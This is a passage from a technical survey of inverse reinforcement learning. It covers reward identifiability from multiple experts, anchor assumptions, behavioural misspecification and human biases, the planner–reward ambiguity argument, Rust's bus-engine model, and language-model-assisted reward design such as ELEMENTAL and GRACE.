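The rank is the number of independent equations, and each of the $2n$ columns corresponds to the unknown value of one state for one expert. In the two-state example the rank is 3, as required. The test is unreliable if the observer has only estimated the transition probabilities, because estimation errors can make two identical environments look different. Rolland and colleagues give a stricter version that requires the difference between the environments to be large compared with the estimation error.

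Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if they have different discount factors and the actions differ sufficiently in where they lead. The two-state environment meets this condition too. On a grid of 100 squares, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward up to a constant from two experts whose moves went astray at different rates, and again from two experts with different discount factors.

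Rolland and colleagues point out that a single expert who adapts to changing conditions can provide demonstrations in both environments, as long as the expert's reward stays the same. A commuter who drives the same road in light and heavy traffic might qualify. Using different discount factors is less practical, since an observer rarely knows how much a person discounts the future. But Rawat and Rust cite a 2024 result by Yao and colleagues that demonstrations from experts with different planning horizons can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors.

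### Things the expert can't influence

Demonstrations from any number of experts cannot fully determine the reward if part of the state evolves on its own, such as the weather or the stock market. A farmer might value every sunny day at 5 or at 500. The farmer can't change the weather, so this value never affects a decision, and watching farmers in other climates doesn't reveal it either.

This ambiguity is harmless, because a preference about the weather won't affect decisions in a new climate either. Rolland and colleagues therefore asked only whether every reward that fits the observed experts leads to an optimal policy in a particular new environment. They prove that this holds if and only if watching one more expert in the new environment would not narrow down the reward further.

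Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid with wind, where the state includes the wind's direction and the wind pushes the agent one square. No number of experts was enough to recover the reward, but four experts with different wind patterns were enough to train an agent for other patterns. They suspect that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

In a second test, a firm decides how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. The model has 400 states, so recovering the reward from two firms requires a rank of 799, but the rank was only 552. Rolland and colleagues could still predict how a firm would behave if its productivity were much more volatile. They then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features: sales, capital after depreciation, and investment. With this assumption, they recovered the weights exactly,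 with not even a constant left undetermined.

### Restricting the reward

Assuming a linear reward with few features rules out some alternatives in advance. So does assuming that the reward depends only on the state, as Fu and colleagues did for AIRL. In the two-state environment, a shaped reward that does not depend on the action must be the same for staying in A as for leaving it. The potentials of A and B must therefore be equal, so shaping can only add a constant, and one expert is enough to determine the reward up to that constant.

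According to Cao and colleagues, Fu and colleagues did not state precisely which actions their result required. Cao and colleagues give an exact condition and extend it to environments with random outcomes. Rolland and colleagues note that two experts with different discount factors have to meet the same condition. Assuming that the reward does not depend on actions therefore helps about as much as finding a second expert.

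Data can sometimes show that the assumption of a state-only reward is false. If the reward in the two-state environment depended only on the state, a maximum causal entropy expert would choose to be in B next with the same probability from either state. The expert who moved from A to B 70% of the time and stayed in B 90% of the time can't have such a reward. An observer who wanted to keep the assumption would have to treat the difference as noise.

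A deadline can also help reveal the reward. Kim and colleagues (2021) studied tasks with a fixed number of steps, no random outcomes, and a reward that stays the same throughout. Cao and colleagues extended their result to random outcomes and to a known reward at the end. The last step has no future, so the expert's choices there depend only on immediate rewards. In the two-state environment with λ = 1 and no final reward, an expert with one decision left moves out of A half the time, because both actions give a reward of 0. Under the shaped reward, the expert would move out of A about once in 8,000 times.

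One step earlier, the expert moves out of A 64% of the time because it has one more chance to earn the reward in B. The observer can use the change from 50% to 64% to work out how much better B is than A with one decision left. If the task is long enough and the actions are varied enough, such changes determine the reward up to a constant. The observer needs recordings of many attempts to estimate how the policy changes as the deadline approaches.

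### Choosing what to observe

A perfect expert's choices don't provide frequencies that show how much better one action is than another, but an observer can learn more about the reward by choosing the environments in which the expert acts. Amin and Singh (2016) studied this approach, which, according to Cao and colleagues, can recover a reward that depends only on the state, up to an added constant and a scale factor.

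The country road shows how well-chosen environments help, although its reward also depends on the action. On the original road, a perfect driver who always overtakes reveals only that the cost of overtaking is below about 3.8. If attempts succeed with probability $p$, a perfect driver overtakes when the cost is below about 4.74$p$. The observer can change $p$, perhaps in a driving simulator, and narrow down the cost:

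| Chance of success | What a driver with a cost of 2 does | What the observer can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Overtakes | Cost below 3.79 |
| 0.4 | Follows | Cost above 1.89 |
| 0.6 | Overtakes | Cost below 2.84 |
| 0.5 | Overtakes | Cost below 2.37 |

Each further test can halve the remaining range.

### Fixing some rewards by assumption

Economists can rarely run such experiments, and they usually resolve the ambiguity by making assumptions about the reward. Rawat and Rust describe two common ones. One is that the reward follows a formula with few unknown parameters. The other is that the reward for one action in each state, the anchor action, is already known, and it is often set to zero. This fixes $n$ rewards, and the policy then provides exactly enough numbers to compute the rest.

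The result depends on whether the anchor is right. In the two-state environment, moving really does pay 0 in both states, so an economist who assumed this would recover the true reward. One who assumed that staying pays 0 would get:

| Choice | True reward | Reward if staying is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A | 0 | 9 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 0 |
| Move from B | 0 | −10 |

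This reward explains the original behaviour perfectly, representing the benefit of living in B as a bonus for moving there and a penalty for leaving. But if moving out of A became impossible, it would predict that people keep trying forever because each attempt earns them 9. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous" for this reason.

Some predictions are the same whichever anchor the economist picks. Suppose a government pays people an extra 0.5 for each period they stay in B and nothing else changes. Adding 0.5 to the reward for staying in B in both columns of the table leaves the difference between the columns unchanged, so both still imply the same behaviour. Predictions about behaviour under new transition probabilities can differ with the anchor. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) on which predictions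 don't depend on it.

### How impossibility and recovery fit together

Skalse and Abate prove that a reward can't be guaranteed to transfer, while Cao and colleagues recover one that works in any environment. These findings are compatible because the impossibility results concern a single policy in a single environment and allow any reward that depends on the state, the action and the next state. Each remedy either adds observations or rules out some of these rewards.

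The results for two experts rely on a second policy and on the assumption that the reward depends only on the state and action and is the same in both environments. In a single environment, ignoring the outcome loses no generality, because one can replace the rewards for the possible outcomes with their average. But Skalse and Abate point out that this replacement is valid only for one set of transition probabilities, because the average changes when the probabilities do.

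If the assumption is false, the demonstrations of two experts can fit the same wrong reward. Suppose the true reward in the two-state environment is 1 for each successful move from A to B, and 0 for everything else. The average reward for trying to move from A to B is then 1 where moves always succeed and 0.1 where they succeed one time in ten, so the two experts don't share a reward of the assumed form. The equations still have a solution, unique up to a constant. It gives 0 for both actions in A, 0.11 for staying in B and 1.11 for moving out of B.

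This reward explains both experts perfectly. In a third environment, however, leaving B is impossible. An expert with the true reward would have no reason to prefer either action in B and would choose each half the time, but the recovered reward predicts that the expert will try to leave 73% of the time.

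## When the expert does not behave as assumed

Every method for inferring a reward needs a behavioural model, and the standard models assume the expert is optimal or makes random mistakes. But people's mistakes are often systematic. A mismatch between the assumed model and how the expert chooses is called misspecification. More recordings of the expert don't fix it and can make the observer more confident in the wrong reward.

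### How people depart from the standard models

The standard models use exponential discounting, which has a fixed discount factor. Research on people and other animals suggests that hyperbolic discounting describes their behavior better. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward $t$ steps away has weight $1/(1+kt)$, where a larger $k$ means more impatience. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of a person considering joining a gym. Joining costs 1, exercising one step later costs 16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. With $k=1$, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so the person joins. At the gym, the rest of the plan is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person leaves without exercising.

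Only exponential discounting never produces such reversals. With any other kind, it isn't obvious whether the best policy is to exercise or to go home. Skalse and Abate show that when someone discounts in one of these other ways, an observer generally can't infer enough about the reward to identify the right policy, even if the observer knows how the person discounts.

Many people also dislike losses more than they like equal gains. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) models this by counting a gain of $r$ as $\ln(1+r)$ and a loss of $r$ as $-c\ln(1+r)$. With $c=2$, an even chance of winning or losing 100 is worth about −2.3, so the person turns it down. An observer who assumes that people maximise expected reward would need another explanation for the refusal, such as a dislike of betting.

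False beliefs cause similar errors. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. If the observer assumes that the person knew this, the person seems to have wanted to go for a walk. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. An observer who assumes that people make only random mistakes cannot tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later than they did.

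Some actions may not express a preference. If someone attacks a pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex, it is debatable whether an observer can learn anything about the pilot's values from the blow, and the same is true of habits. The observer can also be wrong about which options the expert knows about. A commuter who has never heard of the new tram line will appear to dislike trams. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) showing that wrong assumptions about the available options can sometimes be catastrophic for the inferred reward.

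### A doughnut on the way to the café

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a person who sets out for a vegetarian café but comes to a doughnut shop on the way and eats there instead. Suppose the café is worth 15 to this person and the doughnut 10. The shop is four minutes from the starting point, the café is six, and the person discounts hyperbolically with $k=1$ per minute.

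| Where the person is | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/5 = 2.0 | 15/7 = 2.1 |
| Outside the doughnut shop | 10/1 = 10 | 15/3 = 5 |

After several such trips, an observer who assumes noisy optimality will conclude that the person prefers doughnuts. An assistant trained on this reward would order doughnuts for tomorrow's lunch. But the person would order from the café if choosing a day ahead, because both meals would then be equally far off.

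Temptation seems to explain the route better. On the map that Evans and colleagues used, another branch of the doughnut shop was closer to the start, so a person who had wanted a doughnut all along would have gone there. A model that leaves out temptation can only treat the longer walk as noise.

Evans and colleagues use Bayes' rule to infer a person's preferences, beliefs and discounting together. They allow for naive people, who don't expect to give in to temptation, and sophisticated ones, who take a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop. In one test, the person ate doughnuts on two trips out of three. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts, while their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. That is not much better than even, and it depends on the prior, rising as the observer expects less noise.

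In an experiment, 120 people were asked to explain trips like these, and they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. But they had already seen two trips that suggested a preference for the café. The experiment also shows only that people's inferences resemble the model's, because the diner is imaginary and has no true preference to check them against.

Steinhardt and Evans show how extra data can make the inference worse. In their simulation, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task and does it on the last. An optimal agent would do it on the first day or never, because finishing early brings slightly more reward. After six days, an observer who assumes noisy optimality is very confident that Alice doesn't care about the task. When she finishes it, the observer's estimate returns to roughly where it started, because the observer now attributes all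 nine days of behavior to noise. An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

Checking how well a model predicts behaviour may not expose the error. In another of their examples, a person does boring work for 99 days to reach a goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work is right 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could score lower if it makes a few small mistakes elsewhere.

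### Which errors matter

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) call a behavioural model robust to an error if an observer who makes that error is still guaranteed to infer a good enough reward from unlimited data. In their longer 2024 paper, they work out which errors the three standard models are robust to, both when the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly and when it only has to get the best policies right.

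| Assumed model | Errors that leave the whole ranking correct | Errors that leave the best policies correct |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | A wrong noise level | Any, if the expert takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on randomness | No simple description |
| Optimal | None | None |

A wrong noise level is harmless because it only rescales the reward, which leaves the ranking of policies the same.

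Confusing the two noisy models can lead an observer to the wrong conclusion about which policy is best. On the country road, a maximum causal entropy driver with an overtaking cost of 2 overtakes only 42% of the time, although overtaking is the best policy. An observer who assumes this driver is Boltzmann-rational infers a cost of about 4.1 and concludes that it is better to stay behind the lorry.

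All three models infer the wrong reward when the discount factor is wrong. Suppose an impatient driver with a discount factor of 0.5 stays behind the lorry because overtaking carries a penalty of 2. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the penalty must be above 3.8. An automated car that plans with this inferred penalty and a discount factor of 0.9 would also stay behind the lorry, although overtaking would be better under the true reward.

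Inverse reinforcement learning can also infer the wrong reward when it assumes the wrong transition probabilities, including when the expert has false beliefs about them. Suppose a driver believes that attempts to overtake succeed 80% of the time, but the real figure is 30%. With a cost of 2, the driver tries to overtake. An observer who assumes that the driver knows the real figure will infer a cost below 1.42, and an agent trained on that reward will repeat the driver's mistake.

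Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. This happens for the same reason that transfer to a new environment can't be guaranteed, and these too are worst-case results.

Observers can also slightly misestimate how often the expert takes each action, because they have a limited number of recordings. Skalse and Abate consider any behavioural model in which small changes to the reward cause only small changes in behaviour, which includes both noisy models. They prove that under such a model, two almost identical policies can come from rewards that rank all policies in opposite orders. For example, suppose a Boltzmann-rational expert with α = 1 chooses between two actions whose rewards differ by 0.01. The expert takes the better one 50.25% of the time. If the observer records 49.75%, the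 inferred preference is the exact opposite of the true one. The observer would need about 150,000 recorded choices to be reasonably sure which action the expert prefers.

The proof relies on rewards like these, which are very close to zero. Skalse and Abate say experts are unlikely to have such rewards and algorithms are unlikely to infer them, so setting a minimum size would be natural. If the two rewards differed by 1 instead, the expert would take the better action 73% of the time, and a small error in the recordings wouldn't reverse the answer.

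### More realistic behavioural models

An observer who knows about a bias can include it in the model. Chan and colleagues tested how much this helps by simulating people with different biases, each produced by changing one part of the Bellman equation. For example, lowering the discount factor makes a simulated person short-sighted, and raising the probability they assign to good outcomes makes them optimistic. Chan and colleagues then calculated the probability that Bayesian inference gave to the true reward.

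When people had other biases, assuming they were Boltzmann-rational could be worse than ignoring the recordings and keeping the prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person goes to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away for them to consider when planning. Under the Boltzmann-rational model, this choice makes sense only if the nearby reward is not much smaller than the distant one. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength still gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

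A biased person can reveal more about their reward than a rational one if the observer models the bias correctly. In a simulated motorway merge with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved in much the same way under all four, so watching them removed only 0.3% of the observer's uncertainty about the reward. Drivers who planned three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and watching them removed about half. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. But all the people in their study were simulated, and each had one known bias.

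### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so an observer might hope to infer the biases and the reward together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't settle both. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases. Many pairs produce the same policy, as with the person who stops for a doughnut:

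| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Plans ahead but gives in to temptation | The café is worth more than the doughnut |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Ignores the reward and follows a fixed policy | 0 for everything |
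| Reverses the sign of the reward, then plans like the first planner | The first reward with its sign reversed |

These pairs predict the same action in every situation, so observing the person in more environments doesn't help tell them apart. By contrast, a second environment can often reduce the ambiguity that remains when the behavioural model is correct.

The usual remedy would be Occam's razor, which prefers the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Their argument has three steps:

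1. Anyone who has a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ can get the policy π by applying one to the other. This takes only a short extra program, so $K(\pi)\le K(p,R)+c_1$ for some small constant $c_1$.
2. Each of the three pairs in the middle of the table needs only the policy and a short extra program, so its complexity is at most $K(\pi)+c_2$. It is therefore at most $K(p,R)+c_1+c_2$ for every pair that fits, which makes these three pairs almost as simple as any explanation can be.
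3. Reversing the sign of the reward twice, once in the reward and once in the planner, also takes only a short program. The last pair in the table is therefore about as simple as the first.

They also conjecture that the right pair is considerably more complex than the simplest ones. It would have to specify the exact size of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle questions people disagree about, including what counts as rational in some well-known choices between gambles.

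### How strong the argument is

The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. This assumption is mild, because reversing a sign or searching for the highest value takes a line or two in ordinary languages. Simplicity would pick the right pair in a language where that pair is a single character, but whoever designed that language would already need to know the answer.

Even small differences in program length could matter, because simplicity priors typically halve the probability for every extra bit. A pair ten bits longer would be about a thousand times less likely. But we have no reason to expect this to favour the right pair, because a program that searches for the lowest value is just as short as one that searches for the highest.

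The conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. If people do have something like a goal and a planning procedure in their heads, that pair might be the shortest description of their behaviour. But the proved steps would still hold, so the right pair would be about as simple as the degenerate ones, and simplicity wouldn't be a good reason to choose it.

Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the degenerate pairs nearly as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude the three simplest pairs, but a combination that uses one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

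People often agree about what others want and when those others are being irrational, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose building a small set of them into the algorithm to help it infer preferences.

Another reply is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In one example, Alice has a very strong poker hand, but her opponent Bob is betting as if his is even stronger. She calls. She may want his money and judge from the odds that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and judge from his confidence that she will. The calculations behind the call differ, so someone who could read them could tell which she wants. That requires knowing what each part of the calculation represents, which is much harder to work out for a brain than for a program with labelled variables.

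### Learning how people plan

Shah and colleagues tested two assumptions. One is that the observer already knows the reward for some tasks and can use those tasks to learn how a person plans. The other is that people are close to optimal. In both cases, the researchers also assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks.

Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator on small grids. Six acted without random noise. One of these was optimal, and the others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident, or naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters. The other six were noisy versions of the same demonstrators. To use the near-optimality assumption, they first trained a neural network planner to imitate optimal agents, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. The table shows how much of the maximum true reward an agent earned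 by planning with the inferred reward, averaged over each group of six.

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Learned planner, starting near optimal | 87% | 86% |
| Learned planner, no such start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimality | 96% | 48% |

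Learning the planner was the safer choice when the observer didn't know whether the demonstrator was noisy. For demonstrators without noise, learning the planner was no better on average than assuming optimality, and an exact planner beat both. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy cancels out the benefit of learning the bias, and that better networks would help.

Systematic biases did surprisingly little harm in this experiment. The exact planner got 96% from naive hyperbolic discounters, although it used the wrong model. Chan and colleagues found much more harm, but they measured the probability given to the true reward, while Shah and colleagues measured how well an agent performed. On Shah and colleagues' grids, an agent could often perform well just by knowing which square was best, and the demonstrators usually reached that square in the end.

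The planner that did not start near optimal behaved as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. It predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves on new grids with 72% accuracy, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. But the rewards it inferred were almost worthless, scoring 2.6% for each of the 12 demonstrators. This suggests that the planner had learned to predict behaviour without using the reward much.

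### Limits on how bad each demonstrator is

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, avoid modelling people's mistakes. The observer only states how far each demonstrator might fall short of the best policy. If demonstrator $k$ follows policy $\pi_k$ and falls short by at most $\varepsilon_k$, a reward $r$ is possible only if

$$\max_\pi V_r(\pi)-V_r(\pi_k)\;\le\;\varepsilon_k$$

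where $V_r(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy π under $r$. The method keeps the rewards that satisfy this condition for every demonstrator.

For example, suppose Anna and Ben want the same things from a route to work. Anna always takes route A, and Ben always takes route B. The observer is sure that A is at most 1 unit of reward worse than the best route and that B is at most 3 units worse, so the observer can rule out any reward function that breaks either limit. Each new demonstrator adds another limit, so the set of possible reward functions can shrink but never grow.

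Kim and colleagues prove that the true best policy is nearly optimal under the remaining rewards if some mixture of the demonstrators is close to that policy and has a small stated shortfall. Their method can also work when no demonstrator is nearly optimal, as long as the demonstrators' limits together rule out every seriously wrong reward. They construct cases where the limit on their method's error shrinks towards zero while maximum entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error. In experiments on grids and on fine-tuning language models, their method did better than the alternatives they tested.

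An assumption about how far the expert may fall short of optimal is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If the allowed shortfall is small enough, the assumption rules out the reversed reward, since an expert who does well under the true reward does badly under its reverse. It never rules out a constant reward, under which every behavior is optimal, so Kim and colleagues add further rules for choosing among the remaining rewards.

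The guarantees hold only if the stated shortfall limits are large enough. If Anna's true shortfall on route A is 2, a limit of 1 excludes the true reward function, and adding demonstrators cannot restore it. A very high limit avoids this mistake but excludes almost no reward functions.

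## Models with a designed form and learned parameters

A designer who already knows part of the reward can write that part down and learn the rest from demonstrations. These hybrid models differ in how much the designer fixes:

| The designer fixes | The data fix | If the designed part is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A formula with a few unknown numbers | The numbers | The model can fit past behaviour and still mispredict the response to a change |
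| A list of features | Their weights | Listed features pick up the effects of missing ones |
| What a language model can read when it writes features or reward code | The weights, or the code itself | The reward may depend on accidental differences between expert and learner |
| A reward, plus the features of a correction | The weights of the correction | Errors outside those features remain |
| A goal | Which states are forbidden | An ordinary dislike can look like a prohibition |

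### One manager's bus engines

Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, used a formula with a few unknown numbers to model the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who managed maintenance of the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, Zurcher could keep a bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. Rust had about ten years of records on 162 buses, but no figures for the cost of maintenance or of the goodwill the company lost when a bus broke down, so he inferred these costs from Zurcher's decisions.

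In the simplest version, the rewards are

$$R(x,\text{keep})=-\theta x+\varepsilon_0,\qquad R(x,\text{replace})=-C+\varepsilon_1$$

where $x$ is the mileage since the last replacement, in units of 5,000 miles. The designer fixes this form, and the data set θ, the rate at which monthly costs rise with mileage, and $C$, the cost of a replacement. The two ε terms are preference shocks that Zurcher knew about and Rust didn't, such as a driver's report that an engine was running smoothly, or a lack of free service bays. Without them, Zurcher would have replaced every engine at the same mileage. In the records, the mileage at replacement ranged from 82,400 to 387,300.

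For the 37 buses bought in 1975, Rust estimated θ at 0.0023 and $C$ at 10.08. The units are arbitrary because nobody can observe the size of the shocks, but Zurcher told Rust that replacing one of these engines cost $7,513, so one unit is worth about $746. The monthly cost of keeping an engine therefore rises by about $1.71 for every 5,000 miles, and an engine with 250,000 miles on it costs about $85 a month more to keep than a new one. On the newer buses, the monthly cost rises by about $3.91 per 5,000 miles, which would explain why Zurcher replaced their engines earlier even though each replacement cost $9,499.

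### Predicting the response to a new price

A clone of Zurcher, trained to predict replacement from mileage, would make the same prediction whatever an engine cost, because the price hardly varied in its training data. Rust's model has a separate term for the price, so one can change only $C$ and solve the Bellman equation again. The table gives approximate results for the 1975 buses, with Rust's estimates for two discount factors that he set himself, 0.9999 per month and 0. With a discount factor of 0, Zurcher is myopic and considers only the current month's costs.

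| Cost of a replacement | Years between replacements, discount factor 0.9999 | Years between replacements, discount factor 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $3,757 (half) | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| $7,513 (actual) | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| $9,391 (25% more) | 9.3 | 11.4 |

The two versions' predictions agree at the actual price, where the data come from, but at half that price the myopic version predicts almost twice as many replacements as the other. The myopic version can explain why Zurcher replaces engines only if his monthly costs rise by about $70 for every 5,000 miles, compared with $1.71 in the other version.

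The records are barely enough to distinguish the two versions. For the 1975 buses, Rust's test of the myopic version gave a p-value of 0.053. Pooling all the buses gives stronger evidence against it, but another of his tests showed that the older and newer buses have different costs, so a pooled model is wrong. *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2021) repeated the analysis and found two types of error in the original. According to the description of the replication data, correcting the data processing changes the estimates modestly and leaves the p-values essentially the same.

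Rust also relied on judgement to choose the shape of the cost curve. He tried costs that rise in a straight line, costs that level off and costs that rise ever faster, and his test could not reject any of them, even with 8,156 monthly observations. He preferred the straight line and the square root because they were simple, fitted well and agreed with what he knew about buses. *Did Harold Zuercher Have Time-Separable Preferences?* (2024) extends the model with risk aversion and the revenue from running the bus.

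The model leaves out some possible responses to a new price. Rust noted that the company moved its older buses to charter work and quieter routes, which is an alternative to replacing their engines. If engines had become more expensive, Zurcher might have done more of this. The model treats a bus's mileage as outside his control, so it can predict only that he would have waited longer before replacing an engine.

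### What a missing feature does

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee limits the loss of value to ε, the gap between the agent's feature expectations and the expert's, but only if no feature is missing. Suppose the true reward is $w\cdot\phi(s)+\rho(s)$, where the missing part ρ is never larger than $b$ in either direction. Matching the features places no limit on how the agent behaves with respect to ρ. At worst, the expert earns $b$ from it at every step and the agent earns $-b$, so the guarantee weakens to

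$$|V(\pi)-V(\pi_E)|\;\le\;\varepsilon+\frac{2b}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, the extra term is 2, which is a fifth of the largest possible return when rewards are at most 1 per step.

A missing feature also distorts the weights of the features that are present. Suppose a driver avoids streets with schools, and the narrow streets in town are exactly the ones with schools. When one of two otherwise equal routes passes a school, the driver takes it 12% of the time. If the only feature is the number of narrow streets, the maximum entropy model gives it a weight of about −2 and predicts this town's driving perfectly. In a town with narrow streets and no schools, the model still predicts that the driver will take the narrow street 12% of the time, but the driver takes it half the time. For wide streets with schools, the model predicts half and the driver takes them 12% of the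 time.

Rust's model may be missing a feature of this kind. It assumes that mileage is the only link between one month's shocks and the next, so an engine that runs badly in March is no more likely to run badly in April than another engine with the same mileage. But real faults often persist. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive and say it is meant to keep the computation manageable.

### Selecting features automatically

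One remedy is to start with far more features than needed and use the data to select among them. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan et al., 2024) generates candidate features from a robot's state variables and from products of two or three of them. Under maximum entropy, the log-probability of a path is its reward plus a constant, at least when outcomes aren't random. If a feature belongs in the reward, its total over a path should therefore correlate with the path's probability.

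Their method estimates these probabilities from the expert's recordings, ranks each candidate by its correlation with them, and keeps the best. It also adds some poor trajectories, labelled as improbable, to reduce overfitting. Maximum entropy then sets the weights. The table shows the true reward earned by agents trained on the result, compared with two simpler choices of features:

| Task | All state variables | Hand-picked features | Selected features | Expert |
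|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 1,157 | 1,233 | 3,108 | 4,242 |
| Hopper | 1,222 | 975 | 2,110 | 2,901 |
| Cheetah | 4,923 | 4,991 | 5,514 | 6,806 |
| Ant | 1,681 | 1,095 | 2,236 | 1,970 |

The researchers chose the hand-picked features themselves after trying several sets, so a specialist might have chosen better ones. The choice of features still made a large difference. All four columns of learned and expert results cover the same tasks, and the learned results differ only in the features used in the reward. Randomly chosen features did worst, with negative scores on two tasks.

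The selected rewards have 10 to 20 weights, which a person can edit, compared with 609 parameters in the neural networks used for GAIL and AIRL. Changing one weight made the cheetah run faster or slower on average, although its speed varied a lot in both cases. But the method ranks candidate features one at a time, so it can overlook two features that matter only in combination. It also can't select anything that the recorded state variables don't capture.

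### A language model that writes the features

A language model can propose features with more meaning than products of state variables. In Chen, Moorman and Gombolay (2025), in *ELEMENTAL*, the model writes the features and demonstrations set the weights. The designer supplies a description of the task, the simulator's code for the state, and pictures from a demonstration. The method then works in three steps:

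1. A vision-language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, writes a Python function that computes the features.
2. An approximate version of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning alternates between training a policy and moving the weights towards the demonstrations' feature totals.
3. The program gives the language model the feature totals of both the trained policy and the demonstrations, and the model revises its features.

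The rationale is that language models are good at naming what matters in a task and poor at deciding exactly how much each thing matters. Chen, Moorman and Gombolay tested this against Eureka, in which a language model writes the complete reward, weights included, without demonstrations. Both had nine simulated robot tasks. The scores below are the best of three runs, and higher is better:

| Task | Inverse reinforcement learning alone | Eureka | ELEMENTAL |
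|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.88 | 6.88 | 8.49 |
| Humanoid | 2.13 | 3.78 | 4.70 |
| Robot hand (Allegro) | 0.01 | 11.12 | 22.97 |
| Quadcopter | −1.87 | −0.22 | −0.30 |

ELEMENTAL beat Eureka on every task except the quadcopter, by an average of 42.3%. That average includes a 100% improvement on one task where Eureka never produced a reward that would run. Without that task, the average is about 35%. Unlike Eureka, ELEMENTAL was given five demonstrations per task from agents trained on the true reward. It took 168 minutes per task, compared with 68 for Eureka.

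They also changed the ant task in ways that GPT-4o was unlikely to have seen in its training data. When the ant had to run backwards, Eureka's score fell to 5.62, while ELEMENTAL scored 9.30. This supports the division of labour, because the demonstrations show the new direction, whereas a remembered reward for running forwards doesn't help.

Without the third step, the score on the robot hand fell from 22.97 to 0.02. But comparing feature totals is an imperfect way to find a missing feature, because a feature that nobody has written has no total. A policy can match the expert's totals for every listed feature and still behave differently. The pictures can help the language model identify missing features. On a task where a robot arm opens a cabinet, the score fell from 0.36 to zero when the researchers left the pictures out.

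### Reward code that separates the expert from the learner

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the whole reward from demonstrations, with no description of the task. The model is given examples of the expert's states and of states reached by an agent acting at random, and writes a set of Python functions meant to score the expert's states higher. An evolutionary search then improves these functions. In each round, the search picks promising functions, gives the language model their code and states they scored wrongly, and prompts it for a better version. It keeps the functions that best separate the two groups of states, as measured by the classifier score from AIRL.

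If random behaviour is too easy to tell apart from the expert's, the program trains an agent on the best reward function so far and adds the agent's attempts to the negative examples. This exposes reward functions that depend on accidental differences. For example, a function that rewards distance from the starting point might separate an expert from a random walker, but an agent trained on it would move away in any direction, and its attempts would serve as counterexamples.

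In BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with tasks such as finding a ball or opening a door, GRACE used eight expert recordings per task and GAIL used 2,000. The table shows how often the trained agents succeeded:

| Task | True reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open the matching door | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| One reward for many tasks | 95% | 31% | 92% |

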